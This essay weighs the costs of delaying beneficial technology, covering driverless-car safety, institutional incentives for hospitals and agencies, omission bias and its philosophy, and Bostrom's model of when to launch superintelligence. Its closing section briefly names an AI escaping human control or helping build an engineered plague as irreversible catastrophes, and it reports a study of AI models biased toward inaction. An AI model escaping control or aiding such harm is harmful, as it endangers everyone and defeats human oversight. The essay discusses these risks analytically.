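The strongest argument for caution comes from Kalra and Groves themselves. Kalra said that a backlash after a crash, even of a fairly safe car, could stop the whole industry and lead to the greatest loss of life. Groves worried in Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* that the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years". Kalra thought the cars should probably be released when they were somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect.

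The simple calculation can include the risk that a crash leads to a freeze on driverless cars. Suppose test fleets would need ten years to produce a car that is 90% safer. If nothing went wrong, early release would save about 160,000 more lives than waiting. A 20-year freeze after a crash would reduce the lives saved by about 540,000. Early release therefore saves more lives on average only if the chance of such a freeze is below about 30%.

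Two crashes have ended driverless programmes in the United States. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, which General Motors owned. The Cruise car struck her and dragged her, probably making her injuries worse. Cruise stopped all driverless operations that month, and federal regulators later found that it hadn't fully reported what happened.

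The backlash hurt Cruise far more than it hurt driverless cars in general. Waymo drove 9 million miles without a human driver in 2023 and 40 million in 2024. Its mileage in San Francisco rose from 2.5 million to 13.5 million. In 2026 federal investigators opened a case about a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, but Waymo kept expanding.

This is some evidence against a 20-year freeze, but only from two cases. When Cruise stopped, Waymo was already running a service with a good record, so politicians could see that the technology didn't have to fail. Without Waymo, the crash might have ended driverless taxis in California for years. The industry also lost a competitor that might have made the cars cheaper or brought them to more cities.

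Cruise's record before the crash was hard to judge from outside. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person would probably or possibly have reported to the police, 38 of them in 2023, but they couldn't calculate a crash rate because Cruise's mileage wasn't public. Mandatory mileage reports might have revealed trouble early enough to slow Cruise down before anyone was hurt, and would have been little burden to careful companies.

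Phil Koopman, an engineer who studies autonomous vehicle safety, makes a broader objection in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, where he calls reducing net statistical harm only a starting point. An average can hide a group that is worse off. For cyclists, the IIHS study found that Waymo's cars hit them about as often as human drivers did, but it had only three such crashes. Waymo's larger count includes nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with the 65 expected of human drivers, so cyclists seem to be safer as well.

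### Evidence that is still missing

For places that have held back on driverless cars, the most important gap in the safety data is snow. Waymo says none of the cities in its data gets much snow. Minneapolis, Boston and upstate New York get a lot, so a council there can fairly say that nobody has shown the cars are safer on its roads.

But waiting won't produce that evidence, because it has to come from driving the cars in winter. The rule Minneapolis proposed would be a sensible start if it had an end date. Waymo could run with a monitor in every car for one or two winters and report its miles, its crashes and each time the monitor had to take over. If the record was good, the city could then drop the requirement. A permanent rule would keep a driver's wages in the price of every ride, and the service would probably stay small. According to Newsday, Hochul's plan would have let the state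 begin approving tests outside New York City, so New York also lost a way to gather evidence when it dropped the plan.

A survey of passengers could show how much human driving robotaxis replace. At Waymo's reported injury rate, a robotaxi could drive five miles for every mile of human driving it replaced and still reduce injuries. If most passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a train, it would not reduce injuries.

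The estimate also depends on whether the cars must learn each city separately. If they do, a ban in one place only delays that place. Waymo reports 87% fewer injury crashes over its first 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, about the same reduction as in cities where it has driven for years. That suggests most of the learning carries over, so if Minneapolis waits, it could get cars that are already good, as long as other cities don't wait too.

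## Why institutions delay: blame, payment and procurement

Worries about drivers' jobs, more than doubts about safety, kept robotaxis out of Massachusetts. Tools can also go unused because nobody will pay for them or because the buyer has no staff to install them. People who complain about delay tend to blame timid officials, but a braver manager at a hospital without a budget still couldn't buy the tool.

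### Officials who fear blame

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that Congress had held more hearings to criticise drug approvals than his staff could count, but had never investigated a failure to approve a drug. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* reprints an example from Henry Miller, a doctor who worked at the agency from 1979 to 1994. Miller led the team that reviewed the first genetically engineered human insulin. The team was ready to recommend it after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. If something went wrong, he said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

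The FDA approved the insulin in October 1982, about five months after the company applied, so the supervisor's nervousness delayed it by a few weeks at most, and patients could use animal insulin in the meantime. The story is better evidence of how officials think than of the harm that results. Miller later became a critic of the agency at the Hoover Institution, a think tank that favours free markets.

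Patients can't sue FDA reviewers for negligence, so reviewers fear scandal instead. Miller's example is the 1976 swine flu vaccine, which temporarily paralysed a small number of people and led the public to condemn the officials who had approved it. Most people also judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from failing to act. People complain about a harmful drug until somebody withdraws it, but they don't complain about a drug they never had, so the mistake of withholding it can last for years.

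Officials have sometimes faced penalties for delay. AIDS patients organised and attacked the FDA for withholding drugs, and officials felt the pressure. After a 1992 law put the agency's funding at risk if it missed its review deadlines, approvals clustered just before those deadlines. Officials seem to respond to whichever penalties they face, which suggests that whoever sets the penalties can change this kind of caution fairly quickly.

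### How a careful manager can refuse a good tool

Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, turned the blame account into arithmetic. Both work at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. They split the value of using a tool into the value of the results and the value of the credit or blame that people attach to the tool:

$$\text{value of use} = \sum_i p_i U_i + \sum_i p_i d_i C_i$$

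Here $p_i$ is the share of cases that end in outcome $i$, and $U_i$ is the value of that outcome, however the doctor reached it. $C_i$ is the extra credit or blame if the AI changed the decision, and $d_i$ is the chance that anyone finds out.

Their example, with invented numbers, is a clinic whose doctors read scans for cancer. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer. A doctor working alone finds 145 of them and raises 180 false alarms. With AI, she finds 160 and raises 160 false alarms. The clinic gains 2 points for each cancer it finds and 1 for each healthy patient it clears, and loses 10 for each cancer it misses and 1 for each false alarm. It scores 180 points without AI and 400 with it.

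But the AI also changes the doctor's decision for 195 of the patients, sometimes for the worse:

| What the AI led the doctor to do | Patients | Chance that someone traces it to the AI | Credit or blame for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cancer she would have missed | 25 | 1% | +5 | +1.25 |
| Miss a cancer she would have found | 10 | 80% | −30 | −240 |
| Raise a false alarm she would have avoided | 70 | 10% | −2 | −14 |
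| Clear a healthy patient she would have recalled | 90 | 1% | +5 | +4.5 |

Subtracting about 248 points for blame leaves 152, fewer than the 180 the clinic scored without AI. A manager who counts blame as well as results would refuse a tool that finds 15 more cancers and raises 20 fewer false alarms. The ten extra misses account for nearly all the lost points. Cancers that the doctor found aren't reviewed, but a missed cancer often leads to a review, and the reviewers may conclude that the doctor would have caught it without the tool.

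The result depends on the numbers assumed. If reviewers traced 70% of those misses to the AI instead of 80%, the clinic would be slightly better off using it. The example also assumes that a fifth of the patients have cancer, whereas in breast screening the figure is about 7 in 1,000. If the AI changed the same proportion of decisions there, the clinic would gain about 56 points from better results and lose only 20 from blame. The argument therefore fits a clinic for patients with worrying symptoms better than a screening programme. It shows that a sensible manager could refuse a good tool, but it isn't evidence of how many do.

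Lehner and Yeo give the real example of Cruise, which withdrew all its driverless taxis within weeks of one dragging a pedestrian. About a week before that crash, a study had found that the taxis caused far fewer crashes than human drivers. But Cruise had published the study itself and hadn't fully reported the crash to regulators, so some of the reaction was about trust in the company.

In one of the paper's simulations, the doctor accepted the AI's reading only when the AI was confident that a scan showed cancer. The AI could then never lead a doctor to drop a correct diagnosis, and the blame fell to roughly zero. Patients' gain over an unaided doctor was about 15% smaller than when the AI could also clear scans by itself, which is a modest loss if the alternative is no AI. Adding explanations of the AI's reasoning helped patients further but brought the blame back, because a persuasive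 explanation sometimes led the doctor to the wrong answer.

Another remedy follows from the table. If the clinic traced 80% of the AI's successes as well as 80% of its misses, its total would rise from 152 to about 250. Doctors would have to write down their own reading before seeing the AI's, which takes time, but a hospital could do it for a sample of scans. Lehner and Yeo suggest something similar for software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Judges would see predictions from both the old and new programs for a while, because if the new program replaced the old one immediately, reporters could find only the new one's mistakes.

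### Liability for using AI and for doing without it

David Atashroo predicts that courts will punish hospitals for not using AI. If that happened, hospitals would risk some blame for not using it as well as for using it. American law doesn't yet work this way. Doctors are negligent if they give worse care than a reasonable doctor would have given, and courts mostly judge that by what other doctors do. As long as hardly any clinics offer AI eye exams, a patient will struggle to show that a doctor was negligent for not offering one. This kind of liability therefore puts most of its pressure on the last hospitals to adopt a tool and almost none on the first.

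Courts have occasionally gone further. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them. In 1974 the Washington Supreme Court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young woman a cheap, harmless glaucoma test that the profession didn't routinely offer to people under 40. Few other courts followed, and the state's legislature soon passed a law meant to undo the decision. A lawyer could make the same argument about the AI eye exam. Atashroo wrote in MedCity News that patients have begun to sue over diagnoses that available technology might have made sooner, but named no case. No American court seems to have found a hospital negligent for doing without AI.

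For now, most of the legal risk comes from using AI tools. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) that in most states the healthcare provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death after a heart screening. The software's developer escaped liability because its licence left the final decisions to doctors.

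Doctors may also get the blame for disagreeing with AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) summarises a study in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave mock jurors two invented malpractice cases. When the AI had flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist dismissed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. When it had flagged a lung cancer that the radiologist missed, 78.7% did. Both shares were higher than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Installing the tool means there can be a record that the AI caught what the radiologist missed. Lehner and Yeo's example attaches no blame to such cases, in which the doctor would have missed the cancer anyway, so it probably understates the clinic's risk.

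Jurors were less harsh when they learned how often the AI makes mistakes. Telling them this costs almost nothing, as long as the hospital knows the error rate and the judge lets the jury hear it.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, called for laws to protect doctors who use an AI product as intended. It wants AI companies to carry insurance, and it wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be held responsible for tools that doctors are required to use. These changes would make doctors more willing to use AI but might make hospitals less willing to require it. Utah is considering shared liability, and Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions there, has bought malpractice insurance. If insurers will insure the risk at a set price, a hospital can treat it as an ordinary expense.

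Liability is also one reason hospital chiefs refuse some tools. Anderson said hospitals are "deeply concerned" about using AI agents, which act with little supervision, for high-risk tasks. Clinicians may not know why an agent did something, and an agent might take patients' records outside the hospital's protected systems. These are sound reasons to wait, because the hospital would be liable for a mistake it had little chance to catch.

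### Payment that rewards visits

The competing explanation for delay is money. American insurers mostly pay for each visit or procedure, an arrangement called fee-for-service, so a tool that makes visits unnecessary reduces the clinic's income.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with high blood pressure who each come in four times a year at $100 a visit. An AI system that monitors them at home costs $50 a patient and halves the visits. The clinic loses $200,000 in fees and pays $50,000 for the software. Insurers save the $200,000, and patients have fewer strokes. If the clinic has a waiting list, it can fill the empty appointments with other patients and lose only the $50,000, but then insurers save nothing.

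*Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), gives a real example of the same problem. PHTI is a nonprofit that assesses health technology, and its report draws on a workshop with hospitals, insurers, developers and investors, some of whom would gain from better payment. Fewer than one in four American adults with high blood pressure have it under control. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group, built a programme that used home readings, algorithms and pharmacists to treat these patients. The results were promising, but the programme had trouble expanding, partly because there was no lasting way to pay for it.

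PHTI followed this in October with a broader report on why useful AI spreads slowly. According to *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (Owens, 2026), the report concluded that hospitals have been quickest to adopt AI for billing and other administration, while clinical AI faces gaps in payment, evidence and liability. Caroline Pearson, PHTI's director, said administrative tools "are not regulated, and they can make money for the entities that adopt them". One health system earned an extra $1,004 a month per clinician from such tools, according to *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026).

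The same hospital managers who hesitate over clinical AI bought billing software quickly, which is the best evidence that timidity isn't the main obstacle. It isn't conclusive, because billing errors rarely kill patients, so managers also risk less blame for administrative AI.

The history of computer aids for mammograms separates the effects of blame and payment a little better. Those aids did clinical work, and a missed cancer could bring a lawsuit. Yet once Medicare paid extra for them, they spread to most of its patients' screening mammograms. The extra payment overcame whatever caution there was, even though the aids didn't help.

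Payment doesn't always lead to use, though. The AI eye exam stayed rare even after it got a billing code. A clinic that offers it has to buy a camera and find someone to operate it, whereas radiologists could run the mammogram software on images they already had. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, report that the eye exam was still one of only two AI devices, among more than 500 that the FDA had cleared, with over 10,000 paid claims in four years. The other assesses heart disease. Hospitals can use AI without billing for it, so these figures understate use, but they show how rarely FDA clearance leads to payment. Insurers have some reason to hold back, since a review that Jain and colleagues cite found that almost half of the authorised devices had no clinical validation.

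Paying for patients' health is an obvious alternative to paying for visits. Some American doctors' groups and hospitals take responsibility for the total cost of a group of patients and keep part of what they save. But in a survey of 276 such organisations, only a third had adopted digital technology for a common chronic disease, and they used it alongside ordinary care without replacing any. Most had contracts with several insurers and couldn't redesign their clinics for only some of their patients. A former executive told PHTI's workshop that clinicians had also resisted changing how they work, so attitudes matter even where the financial incentives favour adoption.

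The US government has started to act on payment. In November 2026, Medicare decided to recognise software as a medical service. Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* explains that Medicare usually sets prices by supplies, equipment and staff time, which are a poor measure of what an algorithm is worth. The same month, the agency that runs Medicare published a plan to pay for some AI by results. Bettelheim's *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (2026) reports that officials think AI's risks must be compared with the harm patients already suffer from long waits, uneven care and preventable mistakes. They propose to start with lower-risk uses and allow AI more autonomy as evidence comes in.

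Paying by results would be better than paying per use at preventing another mammogram episode. ASPE, the health department's research office, warns that under fee-for-service the time technology saves can turn into more billable work. But results are harder to measure than visits, and a clinic that improves a patient's blood pressure may have trouble proving which tool was responsible.

### Federal agencies

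Unlike hospitals, government agencies have no prospect of income from AI, so payment can't explain their delays, and other obstacles are easier to see. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) draws on job advertisements, agencies' own lists of their AI projects, and interviews with technologists at eight agencies.

In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, 69% more than the year before, though clearer reporting rules explain some of the rise. Five large agencies accounted for over half of these uses. Among projects whose stage was reported, nearly 60% were pilots or hadn't started.

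Brookings found that a risk-averse culture was part of the reason for delay. Technologists who had successfully expanded a pilot often said that a supervisor had explicitly allowed them to experiment and that White House orders had given them cover. These first-hand accounts directly support the view that fear of blame causes delay. But the successful projects are a biased sample, and nobody interviewed a comparable group with equally supportive supervisors whose projects failed for lack of money.

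Many of the other obstacles would stop a fearless official too:

- Of more than 56,000 technical jobs the government has advertised since 2016, just over 1,600 mentioned AI. Pay is low, hiring is slow, and the staff cuts of 2025 may have driven out recent recruits.
- Security reviewers approve a system as it stands on one date, and a major change usually means another review. AI suppliers update their models far more often than the rules anticipated.
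- An agency that wants to collect feedback from the public may need permission under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which takes six to nine months.
- Budgeting starts a year and a half before the money arrives.

Because of the federal budget calendar, some delays matter much more than others. The federal financial year starts in October. An official who decided in December 2026 to ask for a new AI system had already missed the start of planning for October 2027, so new money would normally come in October 2028. Waiting until February to decide would not delay the money, but waiting until the following summer could delay it by a year. Agencies can sometimes shift existing money or borrow from a central technology fund, but they generally have to repay the fund, which puts some of them off.

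Public distrust adds to the delay. About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, according to a Pew survey that Brookings cites. The distrust has some basis. A badly run automated system in the Netherlands caused so much hardship that it helped bring down the government. More than 85% of the high-impact AI systems that American agencies were using in 2025 lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks. Agencies can be slow to adopt AI and then careless in using it, so simply telling them to be less cautious could make them more careless.

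### If the person in charge said yes

Nobody has measured how much of the delay each cause accounts for. A rough way to find out in a particular case is to ask what would happen if the person in charge agreed tomorrow. Miller's insulin would have reached patients within weeks, because the evidence was in and the company was ready to sell. Attitude was the only obstacle, as it probably is for a cheap tool that a clinic's staff already know how to use, or a federal pilot that has its money and security clearance and is waiting for a supervisor's signature. In these cases, a written order from senior leadership can help a lot, since it moves the blame to someone better able to bear it. A rule that a committee must name the evidence it is waiting for can also help a lot.

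Mass General Brigham had already approved its blood pressure programme, so it needed a payer, rather than encouragement, to expand it. Smaller hospitals need money just to test AI, because they lack the staff to do it. Atashroo notes that academic medical centres, which can afford expert committees, make up less than 5% of American hospitals. Sharing test results and simple evaluation kits would be cheaper than having every hospital repeat the work.

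A hospital can reduce some of its legal risk by changing how doctors use a tool, but only legislators or courts can decide who pays when an AI agent hurts someone, and only Congress can shorten the federal budget calendar. A hospital chief who refuses an agent because the hospital would carry all the liability is responding sensibly to current law, and would probably decide differently if the vendor shared the risk.

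## Whether harm from not acting counts as much as harm from acting

Fear of blame can lead a manager to refuse a good tool. But even if nobody were blamed, many people would judge refusing a good tool less harshly than adopting a harmful one, because they think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. The cost-of-delay formula counts both deaths equally, so if they are right, it favours speed too much.

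The disagreement can be expressed as the number of deaths, $w$, that a tool must prevent to make up for each death it causes. If $w$ is 1, an institution should adopt any tool that prevents more deaths than it causes. If $w$ is 2, the tool must prevent more than twice as many deaths as it causes.

### How much vaccine risk people accept

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 20 people to imagine a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 young children. A vaccine stops the flu completely, but its side effects sometimes kill. Each person gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own one-year-old. Parents who cared only about the child's survival would accept any rate below 10. The average answer was about 5.5, which implies a $w$ of about 1.8. Answers were much the same when people were asked about supporting a law requiring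 the vaccine.

People's answers changed with details that did not affect a child's chance of dying. If vaccinated children died because the vaccine did not stop the flu, people accepted a rate of about 7. If the vaccine was dangerous only to children with a certain body chemistry, and no test could identify them, people accepted about 3.2, which implies a $w$ of roughly 3. Telling people that only some children were at risk from the flu had no clear effect.

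Ritov and Baron called the reluctance omission bias, and thought it came from applying a sensible rule too broadly. People who do harm usually know more and intend more than people who fail to prevent it, so it makes sense to judge them more harshly. But a parent who knows both death rates is equally informed either way. They also argued that if you must either kill 5 people or let 10 die, all drawn at random from the same population, you should kill the 5. Everyone's chance of dying is twice as high if you do nothing, so everyone would want you to act.

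Twenty people is a tiny sample. Ritov and Baron also say that most of their subjects showed no bias, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.5 unless a minority refused almost any risk.

### Later experiments

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, put a similar choice to 103 students and 192 other adults. When the two risks were equal, a clear majority chose to vaccinate. Connolly and Reb think earlier researchers' measures made reluctance look more common than it was. People seemed to choose whichever option they expected to regret less, and for many that was vaccinating. Similarly, *Messaging to Reduce Booster Hesitancy among the Fully Vaccinated* found that people who wanted a COVID-19 booster immediately were much more likely than others to say they would regret skipping it.

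Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020), in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, asked 202 women to imagine a sick child and rate the symptoms. The women rated symptoms caused by a vaccine no worse than symptoms caused by the disease. This is weak evidence against Ritov and Baron, because the women rated how bad the symptoms seemed and didn't choose between risks.

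Other experiments support the bias, at least in how people judge others. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated a classic study with 313 people. In one story, a tennis player knows that a salad dressing will make his opponent ill. Some participants read that he recommended it, and others that he kept quiet while the opponent ordered it. Participants judged harm from acting as moderately more immoral than harm from inaction, but expected more regret over harm from inaction. Researchers had assumed the opposite about regret.

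*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) pooled 21 samples and also found a moderate effect, larger for blame than for decisions, with some signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished. The bias may still matter outside the laboratory. *Nudging Immunity* describes a study in which people who showed it in a hypothetical vaccine choice were less likely to take a free flu vaccine.

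People judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, but the evidence that this makes them refuse good options is more mixed. Experiments can't show that the harsher judgement is a mistake. *Nudging Immunity* itself says such tendencies aren't necessarily irrational, and many philosophers agree.

### The case that doing harm is worse

*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Philippa Foot, 1967) compares two medical cases. In the first, a patient needs a hospital's whole supply of a scarce drug, and five more arrive who could each survive on a fifth of it. The doctors give it to the five, and the first patient dies. In the second, doctors could save several patients by killing a healthy person and making a serum from the body. Nearly everyone accepts the first choice and rejects the second, even if the serum would also save five people.

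Foot explains this by distinguishing the duty to help people from the usually stronger duty not to injure them. Doctors who divide the drug are choosing whom to help, while doctors who make the serum injure one person to help others. Foot says even the strictest duty to help is weaker than the duty not to injure, since parents may not commit murder to feed their starving children.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argued that the duty not to harm people should be stronger than the duty to help them. If others could injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would in effect belong to the community. It is yours only if your refusal can sometimes outweigh other people's greater needs.

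The best-known objection to the distinction between doing and allowing harm comes from James Rachels, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts. One man drowns his young cousin in the bath. Another plans to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Few people think the second man behaved any better. Quinn replied that the distinction is about how strong a reason someone needs to justify the harm. Neither man had any justification, so they can be equally wicked.

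*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* raises a different objection, that the distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it doesn't matter in the right way to the people who might be harmed. A woman with a missed cancer has little reason to care whether an AI reader overlooked it or a committee kept the AI out of the clinic.

Thought experiments about runaway trolleys give a rough idea of how large $w$ could be. Most people think a bystander may turn a trolley away from five people and onto one, which makes $w$ less than 5. Frances Kamm, a philosopher, points out that if there are five people on each track, the bystander must leave the trolley alone, so $w$ is more than 1. The serum case needs a $w$ above 5, but there the doctors need the victim's body. A hospital that installs an alert doesn't need anyone to die, so the trolley is the better comparison. (Judith Jarvis Thomson,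 who invented the bystander version, later decided that turning the trolley was wrong.)

### Hospitals and regulators are not bystanders

Foot's weaker duty is the one people owe to strangers. Foot says letting a child or an aged relative starve can be murder, just as poisoning them can. A hospital has taken on a somewhat similar responsibility for its patients. It can't offer every treatment and may have to choose where to spend its money, but it can't excuse a patient's death by saying the disease was already there.

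A regulator that keeps a drug off the market does something more active, since it stops a company from selling to a patient who wants to buy. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as doing harm or allowing it. On Foot's view, removing an obstacle that would have halted a harm counts as allowing the harm. Fiona Woollard refines Foot's account by making an exception when the obstacle belongs to the victim. Taking away a drug that a patient already owns would then count as harming her. Preventing her from buying a drug falls somewhere in between, and the case for counting the ban as harming her is stronger if she understands the risk and nobody else would bear it.

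Some official delays are different. The UK National Screening Committee decides what the health service should offer, so when it waits, it withholds help, but it has a duty to look after the women affected. A regulator also has a duty to people a bad product would hurt. This makes $w$ closer to 1 for institutions than for strangers. For a ban on a drug that an informed patient wants, I would put it at 1.

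### The precautionary principle

In its strong form, the precautionary principle forbids anything that might harm health or the environment until someone has shown that it is safe. Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, objected in the early 2000s that such a rule forbids every option. A hospital that turns on sepsis alerts may harm patients with needless antibiotics, and one that leaves them off may let patients die of sepsis, so the rule forbids both choices. Sunstein thought the rule seemed to give an answer only because people notice some risks and overlook others, and he gave slow drug approval as one example.

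Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that hardly anyone needs the strong form. The version governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992 says only that scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. Sunstein did not object to this version, but it gives little guidance, because someone still has to work out which measures are cost-effective.

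Two philosophers have proposed more specific versions of the precautionary principle. Stephen Gardiner would have people guard against the worst outcome only when they can't estimate the odds, the outcome is unacceptable, and they care little about the gains they would give up. Daniel Steel requires that the rule recommending a precaution not also forbid it when applied with the same standard of evidence. If weak evidence of harm is enough to block the sepsis alerts, then weak evidence that patients die without them is also enough to rule out delaying them.

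Both versions avoid Sunstein's contradiction. But neither gives much reason to hold back the medical tools and cars described so far, because patients and passengers care a lot about the gains, and trials and crash records provide at least rough odds. Gardiner's conditions fit a possible irreversible catastrophe much better.

### The reversal test

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 to detect when people prefer things as they are merely because they are that way. Under the test, someone who thinks it would be bad either to raise or to lower some quantity has to explain why the present level is best. Bostrom and Ord designed the test for arguments about making people more intelligent. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* makes the related point that people who worry that concentration drugs could disturb doctors'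 sleep may forget the patients harmed by doctors who can't focus.

In the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, AI raised the share of cancers found from about 74% to 80%. Suppose an official opposes using it because it would lead to treating more harmless cancers. Would the official prefer screening that found only 68%? Some critics of screening would say yes, and their position is consistent. An official who says no has to explain why the share that two radiologists happen to find without AI is the right one.

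Bostrom and Ord also have a harder version of their reversal test. Suppose a shortage left Britain with one radiologist per mammogram instead of two, and the screening programme added AI to keep finding as many cancers as before. An official who would keep the AI once the second radiologists came back thinks that two radiologists with AI are better than two without, and so has little reason to refuse AI now.

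The official can still reasonably argue that the programme understands its present method and can't be sure how the AI will perform in Britain. This argument supports running a trial, and it gets weaker as results come in.

The test can also count against keeping a tool. Given the trial results on kidney alerts, a health service that didn't already use the alerts would have little reason to start, so the NHS should be able to explain why it keeps them.

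Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, used a similar reversal on AI models, which matters if institutions ask these models for advice. They presented each of 218 dilemmas in two versions, in which doing nothing led to opposite outcomes. A biased model might advise letting a scheduled operation go ahead but advise against scheduling the same operation. The eight models chose inaction in both versions for 6% to 55% of the dilemmas. These models are old, and the researchers had picked dilemmas likely to expose the bias. On randomly selected dilemmas, the average rate fell from about 30% to 17%.

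### Consent, who bears the risk, and known victims

Some good reasons for caution have nothing to do with the difference between acting and not acting, though people often run them together.

Lack of consent is the strongest reason to give harm from acting extra weight. A pedestrian never agreed to share the road with a robotaxi, so Quinn's argument about having a say over one's own body applies fully to her. A patient who accepts an AI eye exam has consented, so harm to her needs no extra weight. Consent can also count against delay, since a patient whom a regulator stops from buying a drug didn't agree to go without it.

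It also matters who bears the risk. Ritov and Baron mention an old argument against seeding hurricanes to weaken them. Seeding would reduce the total damage but shift some of it to different people, and officials would be responsible for that. Their own argument that everyone would want you to act works only if the victims are random. If a tool predictably hurts a group that gains little from it, that group has a fair complaint, and harm to it deserves extra weight. Often the better remedy is to keep the tool away from that group, as the World Health Organization did with steroids for premature birth.

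Whether anyone can name the victims afterwards shouldn't matter, but it makes a large difference in court. Ritov and Baron show this with two polio vaccines. The Sabin vaccine occasionally causes polio, and its maker has had to pay for those cases. The Salk vaccine sometimes fails to prevent polio and is less safe overall, but nobody had sued its maker when Ritov and Baron wrote. A child who catches polio because the Salk vaccine failed is just as ill as one who catches it from the Sabin vaccine. Knowing the victims beforehand is different, because a parent who knew that the vaccine would kill her child would refuse it, and the objection to giving it anyway would be that she hadn't consented.

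Neither the trolley cases nor the vaccine experiments fix an exact value for $w$. A reasonable choice is about 2 for harm to people who can't refuse a tool or who predictably lose by it, and 1 for everyone else. Driverless cars show how much depends on that choice. If a car has a share $s$ fewer crashes than human drivers, and we give extra weight to every crash it does have, it is worth allowing when

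$$s > 1 - \frac{1}{w}$$

| Weight on harm the car causes | How much safer than human drivers it must be |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any improvement |
| 1.8 (the average vaccine answer) | 44% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 5 (the upper limit from the trolley case) | 80% |

RAND would have let people buy self-driving cars that were 10% safer than the average driver. Those cars fail the test if harm from acting counts more than about 1.1 times as much as harm from not acting. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which passes even if harm from acting counts five times as much. The table is also too strict, because it gives extra weight to injured passengers, who chose to ride.

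## Delaying the most powerful AI: when an error cannot be undone

Waymo could take its cars off the road the day after a bad crash, and a hospital can switch off an alert that does harm. But an AI that escapes human control, or that helps somebody make an engineered plague, might leave nobody able to stop it. The main reason to be more cautious about the most powerful AI than about a new drug is that a bad enough launch ends all further choices, while an institution that waits can usually still launch a year later. Economists call the ability to launch later option value.

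Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 proposed holding back dangerous technologies, has made the most detailed case for not waiting long. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day. A delay is also irreversible for anyone who dies during it, because they can't benefit from anything that comes after.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

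Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some people do. Without the operation, the patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. The operation might kill her at once, but if it works, she gets many more healthy years. Whether and when to operate depends on how risky the surgery is and how fast surgeons are getting better at it.

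Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy when

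$$(1 - x) \times 1{,}400 > 40$$

This holds for any $x$ below about 97%. On these assumptions, a very risky launch gives the average person more expected years of life than never launching, but Bostrom doesn't conclude that people should accept a 97% risk.

### How long to wait

A more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later, when safety research has made the AI less dangerous. Bostrom's formula for the expected years of life left, if the launch comes after $t$ years, is

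$$E(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\,\left(1 - p_0 e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second multiplies the share of people still alive at the launch by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years of life that follow. $m_0$ is the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40), and $m_1$ is the yearly risk afterwards (1/1,400). The chance of catastrophe starts at $p_0$ and falls at the rate $r$.

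Suppose the risk is 50% today and safety work cuts it by 5% of its current level each year, which makes $r$ about 0.051. Launching now gives a life expectancy of 0.5 × 1,400 = 700 years. The best time to launch is after 8.8 years, when the risk is 32% and 80% of today's people are still alive, so life expectancy is about 770 years. Waiting 30 years would cut the risk to 11%, but more than half of today's people would have died, and life expectancy would drop to about 610 years.

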